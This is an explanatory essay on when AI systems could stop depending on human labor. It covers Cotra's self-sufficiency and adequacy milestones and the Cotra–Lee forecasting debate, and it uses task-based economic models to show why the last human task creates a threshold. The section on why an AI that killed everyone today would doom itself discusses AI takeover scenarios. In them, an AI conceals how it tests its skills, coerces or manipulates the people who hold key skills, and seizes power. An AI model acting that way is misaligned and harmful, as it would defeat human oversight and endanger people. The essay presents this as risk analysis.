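# Weakest links and thresholds in ending AI's reliance on human labor

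## What it would take for AI to stop needing human labor

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are programs that run only while a lot of equipment keeps working. They run on chips in data centers, which are buildings full of computers with heavy power lines and cooling. Chip plants, or fabs, make the chips from silicon, using machines that only a few firms can build. People mine the quartz for the silicon, run the power stations, move the materials and replace what breaks. The AI production stack is this whole chain, from the mine to the running data center, including the robots and transport that serve it.

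Machines already do much of the work in the chain, and companies are trying to hand over more. Economists have long studied what happens to output and wages as machines take over work. AI safety researchers are also interested because people whose labor an AI system needs have some power over it. Both groups want to know whether that need would shrink a little with each job that machines take over, or remain in full until they take over the last job and then disappear.

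Economists treat production as a set of tasks that a person or a machine can do. The automation share is the fraction of those tasks that machines do. Laundry, for example, can be divided into nine tasks. A person sorts the clothes, loads them, moves them to the dryer, folds them and puts them away, while machines wash, rinse, spin and dry them. Machines do four of the nine tasks, so the automation share is 44% by number. If the machines run for 100 minutes and the person works for 20, the share is 83% by time. By either measure, the laundry still depends on the person, because without them the washer stays empty.

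Output is zero without loading, so it is an essential task here. A second washing machine would not help because washing and loading are complements, which means that more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other. A dryer and a clothes line are substitutes, since either will dry a shirt. Economists express the difference as a number, the elasticity of substitution.

### Self-sufficient AI

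In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) offered a debatable definition of when AI production would no longer need human labor. Commentators were then disputing whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, had already arrived. Cotra, who works at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, thought it had not, but she also thought the term was too loose to settle much. She proposed asking instead when there would be a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems, with their chips, power, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

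To stop needing human labor, AIs would at least have to control robots that could maintain the power supply and the buildings that house the chips, and replace each part as it wore out. Cotra compares this upkeep to the way a living body constantly repairs itself.

Then the AI population would have to grow. At first the AIs might fit more copies onto the same hardware by making their code more efficient or by training smaller models to imitate larger ones. Once those savings ran out, further growth would require mining high-purity quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching circuits onto the wafers with lithography machines (which print patterns with light), and building new data centers and power sources. Over a long enough span the AIs would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran short, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves against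 rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra expects this to require new science well beyond what people know today, and she takes "indefinitely" to mean until growth meets hard physical limits.

The definition of self-sufficiency depends on what machines are set up to do as well as what they are able to do. If AI could operate power plants through robots but people still ran the plants, and then everyone died, the AIs might fail to build and deploy the robots in time. Cotra counts such an AI population as not self-sufficient, or at best doubtful, and considers this dependence on deployment a merit of the definition. She expects the gap between capability and deployment to be short, because AI companies, fabs and equipment makers would race to automate once it made production faster and cheaper. She thinks regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks would delay adoption inside the AI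 industry by no more than a couple of years or so. Much of the later disagreement about dates depends on that estimate.

### Why an AI that killed everyone today would doom itself

Cotra chose this milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world. An AI that wiped out humanity before it was self-sufficient would destroy the labor that kept it running, so it would have to become self-sufficient before it could survive human extinction.

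AI Impacts, a research group, made this argument in more detail in reply to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2022 had described losing to a superior AI as being like everyone on Earth falling dead within the same second. AI Impacts answered that if this happened in a society like the present one, the AI would soon stop running too. Power plants need operators, and the grid has many parts that fail and need replacing. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI runs, last about five to seven years by the group's estimate. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, with a few key firms at each step, scattered across the world. Much of the necessary knowledge is unwritten and passed on through apprenticeship, and rival companies have had trouble copying it.

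AI Impacts concedes that a sufficiently clever AI might work all this out alone. But unless the AI had tried the whole chain first, its future would depend on skills it had never tested. Capable robot hands would not remove the risk, since most people have good hands and still take a long time to learn a trade. Humans would notice the AI testing these skills far more easily than they would notice hidden bad intentions, because running a chip plant is hard to conceal. The AI might instead coerce or persuade the people who have the skills, though it would need the cooperation of a large and widely dispersed group.

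All of this assumes an AI that cares about the future. An AI without long-term goals might not mind destroying itself. AI Impacts points out that such an AI would also have less reason to seize power, but does not rule out something like murder-suicide.

A commenter on the post objected that it misses obvious partial remedies because it never looks at the problem from the perspective of an AI trying to solve it. The commenter accepted that a power-seeking AI would need living humans for more than zero days, and thought the interesting question was how many more. That seems right. If chips last for years, an AI that survived the first months would have years to learn. So the post's argument is strongest against a sudden attack by today's systems and weakens as robots run more of the stack.

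Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could hold robust control of the world while they still depended on people for essential physical work, and that they could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing those people. She therefore warns against postponing safety measures until a self-sufficient AI population obviously exists.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Self-sufficiency is a yes-or-no condition. To describe progress toward it, Cotra (2026) asked in *Six milestones for AI automation* how much output a sector of the economy would lose if all the humans in it stopped working.

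Farming shows why that differs from asking how much machines contribute. Cotra guesses that farmers who gave up tractors, seed drills and combine harvesters and worked like medieval peasants would lose well over 90% of their output. If the farmers left and the machinery stayed, the loss would be 100%, as it would have been in the year 1000. The two losses need not add up to 100%, because people and machines are complements. The 100% figure assumes a long enough wait. A solar farm would feed the grid for some time after its last technician left, so any claim about output without humans should specify a time period.

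Adequacy is the first point at which removing all humans from a sector cuts its output by less than 100%. The AIs may work at a tiny fraction of the old pace, but they can make progress without people. Parity comes when removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing all the people would. People may still be better at many subtasks at that stage, but their labor as a whole matters less than the AIs'. Supremacy comes when removing all the people would raise output. Cotra's example is chess, where anyone who wanted to win as many games as possible per dollar would leave humans out because they add cost but no strength.

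The table gives invented figures for a sector whose output is now 100, apart from the farming row, which uses Cotra's guesses.

| Stage | Output with all humans removed | Output with all machines removed |
|---|---|---|
| Farming today | 0 | well under 10 |
| Just past adequacy | 3 | 10 |
| Just past parity | 25 | 20 |
| Past supremacy | 105 | 2 |

Adequacy in AI production falls just short of self-sufficiency. For example, a fleet of six million chips that each last six years loses a million chips a year. If unaided machines could make only 100,000 a year, the fleet would shrink until losses matched production, at about 600,000 chips. The AIs would survive at a tenth of their former number if the factories could also renew themselves. They would meet Cotra's definition only if output could then grow.

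Cotra applies the milestones to AI research and AI production (the stack itself), two sectors that she expects to set the pace for the rest. In April 2026 she thought AI agents, programs that carry out long pieces of work on their own, probably fell short of adequacy in research. If every human researcher left, she expected the agents to get stuck and progress to stop within weeks. She would not have been shocked to be wrong, and noted that it would be hard to tell when AI reached adequacy because no company would hand its research to AIs that were barely adequate. She guessed that AI would reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years later, and supremacy within another year.

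According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, METR found in a November 2026 report on the AI developer Anthropic that benchmark scores had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but human researchers remained in control and used the models largely as assistants. The models helped the researchers as a tractor helps a farmer, and the gain does not measure what the models would achieve without the researchers.

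Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in response to the METR findings. They now expect that, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, at some point in 2027 a leading company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers with no AI. This milestone is close to Cotra's parity, but covers only research.

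Automating mines, fabs and power plants is a separate step from automating research. In the April post on Planned Obsolescence, her newsletter, Cotra argues that AIs produced by automated research would learn new skills, including how to operate robots and make semiconductors, from far less data than current systems need. Production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control. Someone who doubts that AIs will learn such skills from so little data can accept all her expectations about research and still expect fabs to need people for a long time.

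### Three expectations about the end of dependence

The farming example suggests a threshold. As long as even one essential task requires people, output without them is zero, however many other tasks are automated. Dependence on people would then end once machines could do the last such task, even badly.

Cotra accepts a threshold of this kind in her definition of adequacy, but she does not expect anyone to see it clearly. She expects an ambiguous period in which AIs do most of the research, robots are common, and people still do odd tasks around the stack, with nobody sure how hard those people would be to replace. Because no one is likely to test what would happen if they left, an abrupt change in what machines could do alone might look gradual to observers.

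Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, expects people to remain essential for decades. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee's interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, he predicts that companies will automate 95% to 99% of a job, hire a person for the rest, and then expand that arrangement. A specialized robot bolted to a factory floor is cheaper, more durable and easier to repair than a humanoid, and it needs a person only to set a box of parts beside it or fix it when it breaks. On this view, production can stay almost fully automated and still depend completely on people, because that is the cheapest way to run it.

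Their forecasts are correspondingly far apart. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is possible within five years of January 2026 and more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance at under 10% within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee estimates that it would take ten to twenty years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the abilities of a person to the hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable machines he thinks replacing human labor would require. He bases this on how slowly existing robots have spread. Six years before the interview, he visited a university campus where small wheeled robots from the company Starship delivered lunch, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere. He suspects that repairs, human upkeep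 and thin margins held them back, since the hardware needed no major breakthrough. He says self-driving taxis also work but will still take years to spread.

Lee also worries about tacit knowledge. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Cotra replies first that companies would already have trained AI on much of that knowledge, because automating the work is profitable, and second that a generally capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee partly doubts the first reply. He asks whether a fab would run much faster without its workers, because if it would not, automation would save only their salaries. Cotra answers that the gain would come from building more fabs, since demand for AI chips already strains the leading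 manufacturer, TSMC.

They also differ over what holds robots back. Cotra leans toward blaming their limited intelligence, which the AI industry is improving fast, whereas Lee gives more weight to their hardware, including its dexterity and maintenance costs. Cotra adds that AI might bypass humanoids by designing tiny, partly biological machines that replicate themselves and need no conventional factories. Lee grants that smart enough AI would probably find some way, but thinks a new kind of technology could take decades to develop.

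Both named evidence that would change their minds over the next two or three years. Lee would look at the number of humanoid robots and, above all, their cost and how easily they can be repaired. Many cheap, reliable robots would move him toward an earlier date, even if their hands were poor. Cotra would move her forecast later if general-purpose robotics stagnated or if automation of any kind failed to spread through the stack. She would also like someone to track over time which steps in the stack people still do.

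## Why one missing step can stop all production

Whether the threshold in the farming example holds for other kinds of production depends on how their tasks combine. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that calculates output from the amount or quality of each task. In some production functions, a missing task reduces output to zero, while in others output only falls.

### Fixed proportions and multiplied qualities

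The strictest production function carries the name of the economist Wassily Leontief. Every unit of output needs a fixed amount of each task, so output equals whatever the scarcest task allows:

Y = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Here Y is output, n is the number of tasks, and each x is the number of finished units that one task could support. Suppose a laundry can load 10 baskets a day, wash 40 and dry 25. It finishes 10, or none if loading stops.

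Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, looked at mistakes instead of quantities. His title refers to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components and exploded because the temperature at launch made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction. He measures a worker's quality at a task, q, by the share of its maximum value that the product keeps, on average, when that worker does the task. A q of 0.95 can describe someone who ruins one item in twenty, or someone who takes 5% off the value of every item. Leaving aside capital, which Kremer also includes, the qualities multiply:

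Y = n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

B is output per worker when nobody makes a mistake. Ten workers who each have a q of 0.95 preserve only about 60% of the product's value. If one of the ten has a q of zero, the product is worthless whatever the others do. Adding workers does not help, because Kremer assumes that two mediocre chefs or quarterbacks cannot replace one good one.

### When a zero input gives zero output

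Both formulas have the threshold built in. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function covers a wider range of cases, including those where tasks can replace one another:

Y = (a₁x₁^ρ + a₂x₂^ρ + … + aₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The a's are weights that add up to 1, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Whether one missing task stops production depends on the sign of ρ. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so x^ρ is one divided by a positive power of x. As the amount of one task falls toward zero, its term grows without limit. The outer exponent is also negative, so output falls toward zero. When σ is above 1, ρ is positive, and a missing task adds nothing to the sum, but the other terms keep output above zero.

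The formula would divide by zero at σ = 1, but as σ approaches 1 it approaches a product, x₁^a₁ × x₂^a₂ × … × xₙ^aₙ, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function. If any input is zero, so is the product. As σ approaches 0, the CES function becomes the Leontief function.

The table is an illustration with two equally weighted tasks, A and B. Output is 1 when there is one unit of each.

| σ | 100 of A, 1 of B | Unlimited A, 1 of B | 100 of A, none of B |
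|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | unlimited | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | unlimited | 25 |

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a study of how automation has contributed to American economic growth, say that no factor is essential at σ = 1. The row for σ = 1 explains why this is consistent with the threshold. They are referring to infinite inputs. At σ = 1, an unlimited amount of a single task is enough to make output unlimited, whereas below 1, output stays finite however much A there is, because B limits it. But at σ = 1, output is still zero without B for any finite amount of A.

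In *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides, Autor (2026) asks whether workers would be missed if none of them went to work today. Before full automation, he writes output as computing power multiplied by labor, each raised to a power, which is the case σ = 1. The value of an extra worker then grows as fast as output, so workers would be missed however much computing power there was. Once machines can do every task, he writes output as a sum, in which labor adds to what the machines produce and is worth only the computing power it saves. Autor calls the change from the product to the sum a phase transition.

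The product form makes the threshold sharper than it could plausibly be in a real industry. If labor has an exponent of 0.01, output depends almost entirely on machines. It falls by 0.7% if half the workers leave, by 13% if all but one in a million leave, and to zero if they all leave. Few people would expect a power station to lose only 13% of its output when run by a millionth of its staff, but all of it when run by none. With σ well below 1, a shortage of workers cuts output severely long before the last one leaves, so the fall to zero is easier to believe.

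### Output at 95%, 99% and 100% automation

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3, based on estimates of how easily capital replaces labor. They also calculate what happens when machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. The same calculation shows why an observer could miss the threshold.

Take 1,000 equally weighted tasks and let people do one unit of each, so that output starts at 1. Now give some of the tasks to machines that do unlimited amounts. Because ρ is negative, the terms for those tasks shrink to nothing and only the human terms remain in the sum. If s is the share of tasks automated, the human terms add up to 1 − s, and output is

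Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

With σ = 0.3, the exponent is 3/7. If machines are infinitely productive at automated tasks, automating 95% of tasks raises output to 20^(3/7), or 3.6 times the base, and automating 99% raises it to 100^(3/7), or 7.2 times. The gain is limited because the remaining tasks still run at their old pace.

In both cases, output without humans is zero, because the ten tasks people did fall from 1 unit to 0 and production needs every task. The table also includes a version in which machines do ten units of each task they take over, since real machines' output is limited. The figures are illustrative.

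| Tasks automated | Output with unlimited machines | Output with machines at 10 | Output without humans, machines at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 2.6 | 0 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 6.1 | 0 |
| 99.9% | 19 | 9.2 | 0 |
| 100% | unlimited | 10 | 10 |

When machines take over the thousandth task, the sector's measured output rises from 9.2 to 10. That 9% increase could be mistaken for a good year's growth. Output without humans jumps from 0 to 10 in the same step, and only the last column shows this abrupt change.

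Holding the human tasks at 1 is a cautious assumption, because people whose tasks are automated could move to the ones that remain. Jones and Tonetti show that if workers are equally good at all tasks, the exponent becomes 1/(1 − σ). With unlimited machines, output is then about 72 times the base at 95% automation, instead of 3.6 times, and about 720 times at 99%. Even at these levels of automation, output without humans would still be zero.

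The share of automated tasks could also approach 100% without ending the dependence on human labor. In one long-run case that Jones and Tonetti consider, machines are always useless at the very last task. People do a smaller and smaller fraction of tasks, but the fraction never reaches zero. The effect on economic growth depends on how fast it shrinks.

### Machines that can do the last step badly

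All these zeros depend on the assumption that nothing replaces the people who leave. Often a machine could do a step that people do today, but nobody uses it because people do the step better. Kremer's q can measure the quality of this fallback. Suppose the person at the last human step has a q of 1, and the best available machine would have a q of 0.1. If the machine replaces the person, the product of the qualities falls to a tenth of what it was, and so does output. Output falls to zero only if no machine can do the step at all.

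Roughly the same thing happens in the CES example. With 999 tasks automated and one left to people, output is 9.2. If the people leave and a machine does the last task at a tenth of the human rate, output falls to 1.9, or 21% of its original level. At a hundredth of the human rate, it falls to about 2%. Output without humans rises gradually from zero as the machine improves from useless to mediocre at the last task.

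In terms of the production function, a sector reaches Cotra's adequacy when machines could produce some output at every essential step without human labor. This may happen years before firms use machines for those steps, so the sector's dependence on human labor may end before its last human job does.

The losses from weak fallbacks multiply across steps, though. If people still do two steps and machines manage a q of 0.1 at each, a hundredth of the output remains without people. If people do fifty steps and machines manage 0.9 at each, about half a percent remains. So a stack with many small human jobs can depend on people almost completely even when machines are nearly good enough at each job. Improving the machines by a few percentage points at every step would then greatly increase output without humans. With a q of 0.99 at all fifty steps, 60% remains.

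The position of the bad step also matters. Kremer considers production in stages, where workers can spot a ruined item and stop working on it, and shows that firms will put their most skilled workers at the later stages, because a mistake there destroys more work. The same reasoning applies to machines. Suppose a process has ten steps that take equal work, and the machine at one of them succeeds one time in ten. If that step comes first, each good product takes 19 steps' worth of work on average, because the nine failures use up only one step each. If it comes last, each good product takes 100. A machine economy with a lot of spare equipment might manage in either case, since Kremer's firms can run as many copies of the whole process as they like, but no number of copies makes up for a q of zero.

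At some steps, work may be either good or useless, with nothing in between. If a small error in printing a circuit ruins every chip on the wafer, a machine that sets up the equipment almost as precisely as today's technicians has a fallback quality of effectively zero. Output without humans would then jump when the machine became precise enough.

Even when the fallback improves smoothly, there is a further threshold, because machines wear out. Suppose that, with people, the AI production stack could replace all of its equipment five times over within the equipment's lifetime. Without people, at a tenth of normal output, it would replace only half of its equipment, and each generation would be smaller than the one before. At three tenths, it would replace its equipment one and a half times over and could grow. The threshold is a fifth of normal output, where the stack would replace its equipment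 exactly once and could keep going.

### Why firms automate in bundles

The examples so far have automated tasks in whatever order the illustration required, but firms choose which tasks to automate. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) argue that when task qualities multiply together, firms will tend to automate several tasks at once. The reason is how workers divide their time, which *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a newsletter post on the model, explains step by step.

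A job consists of n tasks, and the worker has h hours to spread over them. The quality of each task is proportional to the time the worker gives it. The firm can rent a machine for any task, at a rent of r, which does the task at a fixed quality θ and takes none of the worker's time. If the firm automates k tasks, the worker divides the same hours among the other n − k, so each of them gets h/(n − k) hours where it used to get h/n. Writing a for the quality that an hour of work produces, output is

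Y = θ^k × (a × h/(n − k))^(n − k)

Suppose a worker divides an eight-hour day equally among four tasks. Each task's quality is proportional to the time spent on it, with two hours giving a quality of 1. Output is the product of the four qualities, so it starts at 1. If a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend two hours and forty minutes on each of the others, which raises their quality to 1.33. The product of those three qualities is 2.37, so output rises as long as the machine does its task at a quality above about 0.42, less than half the worker's original quality. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

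The next table, also an illustration, gives output minus rent for this job when each machine costs 2 units of output to rent. It leaves out the worker's pay, which is the same in every column if the worker stays.

| Machine quality θ | No machines | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | **1.0** | 0.4 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| 1.1 | **1.0** | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | **1.8** | 0.9 |
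| 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.76 | **2.79** |
| 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 3.8 | **5.0** |

As the machines steadily improve, the best number to rent goes from zero to two and then to three, but is never one. At a quality of 1.2, a single machine does not cover its rent, because most of its benefit comes from multiplying the quality of the other tasks, which is still mediocre. Adding a second machine makes the first more valuable. Someone who judged the tasks one at a time would therefore conclude that none was worth automating yet.

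Two other papers explain uneven automation without relying on reallocated time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) attributes it to the order of work, because the gain from automating a step depends on which steps are next to it. *Workflows and Automation* attributes it to learning. If doing routine tasks keeps a worker good at the hard ones, automating the first few routine tasks may add little or nothing, because the worker still does some of them for practice. For example, a maintenance technician might keep doing ordinary inspections by hand to learn to recognize rare faults. Automating the rest of these linked tasks then brings a much larger gain, which could be larger still if the machines also learn by doing.

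### The last human task

In the example, a worker with three machines spends all eight hours on one task and does it at a quality of 4. A machine replacing the worker would have to match that, rather than the quality of 1 the worker achieved in two hours. If pay stays at 1, the machine needs a quality of slightly more than 4 before the firm does better without the worker. Automating the other three tasks has therefore roughly quadrupled the quality a machine needs to take over the last one.

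How far this goes in practice depends on how much the work improves with extra time. Taking all day to load a washing machine, for example, would not make the result four times better. *Automation Enables Specialization* reports a field experiment with supermarket cashiers, who normally scan purchases and collect payment, and who took longer over payments when they scanned faster. In the experiment, cashiers alternated between this job and a redesigned one, and the results supported the idea that automating one task leads workers to put more effort into the others. This fits the focus mechanism, but it is far from showing a fourfold gain in quality, and the finding may not apply to work in chip plants.

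Pay can also rise, because in Kremer's formula the value of a little more skill at one task is proportional to the product of all the other qualities, so every improvement in the machines makes the remaining human's work more valuable. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, cites Autor's 2015 argument that when automation makes some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the human links in the chain gain value. Gans and Goldfarb find that labor income can rise under partial automation for this reason. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans adds that the effect on wages is harder to predict once full automation becomes credible, because the worker is then worth more to the firm, but the firm also has a better alternative.

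However, firms have a strong incentive to automate the last task. The newsletter post compares two firms that could each spend $10 million to automate a task. In one, the worker would still have 19 other tasks, so the firm would keep paying for a worker. In the other, it is the only task left, so automating it would eliminate the whole job. A commenter on the post concluded that such jobs would disappear with "extreme abruptness", after a period in which the people doing them became more and more valuable. That follows if the machine for the last task is affordable and good. But if the worker's added focus keeps the machine uncompetitive, the job persists. The model alone does not show which effect is larger.

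A firm may want to keep a worker even when it could still produce something without them. In the earlier example, a worker with three machines of quality 1.4 produces an output of 11. If a fourth machine replaces the worker, output falls to 3.8, or 35% of what it was. The firm would be foolish to let the worker go, and would pay well to keep them. Rising wages and a firm's reluctance to automate are therefore weak evidence that output without humans is zero, because we would expect to see them whether the last step has no machine or a mediocre one.

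The abruptness that Gans and Goldfarb describe is in adoption, and much of it would average out across an economy because thousands of firms would reach their turning points at different times. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, also finds that smooth technical change moves tasks between jobs gradually, and that reorganization comes in jumps when the number of jobs changes or when interfaces between tasks become standardized. Less of the abruptness would average out in the AI production stack than in most industries, because a few firms control many of its steps. If one of them automated its last human tasks together, most of the world's supply could be produced without people at that step in the time it takes to refit a handful of plants, even if machines had been able to do the work badly for years.

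## What growth models predict when the last task is automated

Economists also use task-based models of whole economies to calculate how fast gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, would rise as machines took over more of the work. Under stated assumptions, these models give rough dates for explosive growth and show how GDP would change before then. Economists didn't build them to find out whether an AI population could survive without people, and GDP is a poor guide to that.

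Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that American growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. Jones, who also wrote the earlier study with Tonetti, attributes this to weak links, the steps that still need people and so limit output. A computer can invert a matrix at enormous speed, but a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting. He expects growth to speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of such steps.

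### When the machine becomes the cheaper option

Jones and Tonetti trace task-based growth models to a 1998 paper by Joseph Zeira. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied the approach to AI in 2019, treating AI as the latest stage in more than 200 years of automation, as Jones (2025) puts it in a set of slides. In their model, the productivity of machines and people at each task stays constant, and machines take over tasks at a pace set by assumption. The remaining human tasks may hold growth back, but growth could explode if AI took over every task in making goods and in producing ideas. An explosion means that the growth rate keeps rising, in some versions so fast that income would become infinite by a particular date. Ideas matter because they make machines better, and better machines can then do more of the research.

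In Jones and Tonetti's own model, firms decide when to automate. A firm gives a task to a machine when

ψₖ / r ≥ ψₗ / w

Here ψₖ is how much of the task one unit of machinery does and r is its rent, while ψₗ is how much one worker does and w is the wage. Each side is how much work the firm gets per dollar, so the firm picks the cheaper option.

Suppose a person can inspect a weld for $10 and a machine can do it for $16. If the machine's cost falls by 10% a year and the person's stays the same, the machine's cost reaches $10 after about four and a half years, and the firm switches. The firm saves nothing at first, because the two cost the same. Ten years after the switch, the machine costs about $3.50 per weld, so the firm saves about $6.50 on each one.

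Jones and Tonetti prove the same result for the economy as a whole. As long as costs change smoothly, switching a task from people to machines adds nothing to productivity growth at that moment. The gain comes afterward, because productivity in the task then grows at the machines' faster rate. They estimate that in American private business since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, which doubles machines' productivity relative to people's roughly every 20 years. They also calculate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950 while existing machines kept improving, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared, or 57% if σ is 0.1 instead of 0.3. The tasks people still did would soon have limited the gains from better machines.

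The result about switching also applies to the last human task. In this model, GDP does not jump on the day a machine takes over that task, because the machine and the worker cost the same at that moment. The economy may also have stopped needing people before that day, just as the welding machine was a usable fallback for years before it became the cheaper option. GDP would jump only if the machine were already much cheaper than the worker when it arrived, say at $6, or if automation were bundled in the way Gans and Goldfarb describe.

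### How much unlimited software would add

Many forecasts of fast growth rest on the idea that AI will make some kinds of work almost free. To work out what that would be worth, Jones and Tonetti use their formula for infinitely productive machines. The share of tasks automated is hard to observe in a real economy, so s here stands for the share of GDP that pays for those tasks today:

New GDP ÷ old GDP = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

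Software is about 2% of American GDP. With σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2%, and with σ at 0.3 by less than 1%. For cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer, they assume a share of one third, which is half of the two thirds of GDP that goes to labor. With σ at 0.3, the formula gives 1.5^(3/7), or 1.19, a gain of 19%. (The paper prints 1.18.)

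Jones later used a larger share, 50% of the economy's inputs, to represent all cognitive labor. Replacing that labor would raise GDP by 19%, according to *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the managing editor of the journal that published his essay. The match with the earlier 19% gain is a coincidence. A share of one half gives 19% only if σ is about 0.2, so the later calculation seems to treat tasks as even harder to substitute for one another. The table applies the formula to all three shares.

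| Tasks that become free and unlimited | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | +0.5% | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| Cognitive work, one third | +11% | +19% | +50% | +238% |
| Cognitive work, one half | +19% | +35% | +100% | +700% |

A task's share of GDP tells us little about how badly the economy would do without it. In the equations behind the software row, with σ = 0.3 as an illustration, losing half of all software would cut GDP by about 3%, losing 90% would cut it by about half, and losing all of it would cut it to zero. Jones draws a related conclusion about safety. He argues that weak links may slow the benefits of AI and speed up the harms, because someone who breaks a single link can do great damage. His example is a person who uses AI to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

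### Three long-run futures

The formula for unlimited software holds the list of automated tasks fixed, but the list grows over decades. Jones and Tonetti compare three futures that differ only in how good machines can become at the hardest tasks.

In one, machines eventually do every task more cheaply than people, within a finite time. Output then depends on machinery alone:

Y = B × K

K is the stock of machinery and B is how much a unit of it produces in a year. Machines now make the machines, so output can grow without anything else growing. Suppose B is 0.4, the economy puts a fifth of its output into new machinery, and 5% of the machinery wears out each year. New machinery then adds 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%, to the stock each year and wear removes 5%, so the stock grows by 3% a year. If better technology doubles B, the stock grows by 11% a year. The explosion is the continuing rise in this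 growth rate, which happens because B keeps rising as ideas accumulate.

In another future, some essential tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti's suggested examples are helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sports. Machines get enormously productive at everything else, but each improvement adds less to output, and growth falls toward the rate at which people get better at the tasks they keep. Jones and Tonetti set that rate at 0.5% a year. Nearly all income eventually goes to workers, even though machines do most of the tasks, because machinery is so plentiful that an extra unit is worth almost nothing.

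In the intermediate case, which Jones and Tonetti treat as their baseline, the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero without reaching it. Automation raises machines' share of income, but improvements make machines cheaper, which pulls that share back down, so it settles at about 36%, close to its current level. Growth may explode or settle at a steady rate, depending on how strongly new ideas lead to further automation.

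They simulate each future twice, first with AI continuing past trends and then with AI breaking from them. In the first calibration, machines throughout the economy improve relative to people as fast as they have in private business since 1950. In the second, they improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

| | Machines take over every task | People always keep 3% of tasks | Human share shrinks toward zero |
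|---|---|---|---|
| Share of income going to machines in the long run | 100% | 0% | about 36% |
| Growth, at the pace of private business | explodes after about a century or more | falls toward 0.5% a year | rises slowly toward 19% a year |
| Growth, at the pace of computers | infinite income before 2060 | eventually falls toward 0.5% a year | infinite income before 2060 |

The last column shows that growth can explode while people are still essential. At the pace of the computer industry, income goes to infinity before 2060, but until then output would still be zero without people. The steady 19% growth in the same column also depends on people, because in the model it is proportional to population growth, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 1% a year. If the population stopped growing, growth in that scenario would eventually fade out.

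### Why the futures look alike for decades

At the pace of private business, growth accelerates slowly, reaching only 2.5% a year by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with constant growth. For about 75 years, the three futures have almost the same growth and income, although one ends in explosive growth and another in stagnation.

The reason is that machines take over tasks in order, from those where they have the greatest advantage over people to those where they have the least, and the three futures differ only in the last of these tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate, by asking a chatbot, that machines did 81% of tasks in private business in 2023, which left 19% to people. Historically, machines have taken over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. If that pace held, the human share would take about 110 years to fall to 3%, the point at which the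 future with permanent human tasks diverges from the others. In the simulation the pace increases, so they diverge sooner.

Economic statistics would give little warning before people stopped being essential. For decades, GDP growth would be the same whether machines were eventually going to take over every task or leave some to people forever, and the share of income going to machines would not help much in telling the two cases apart. Testing machines on the hardest tasks, for example to see whether any can repair a lithography tool at any cost, could show the difference long before GDP did.

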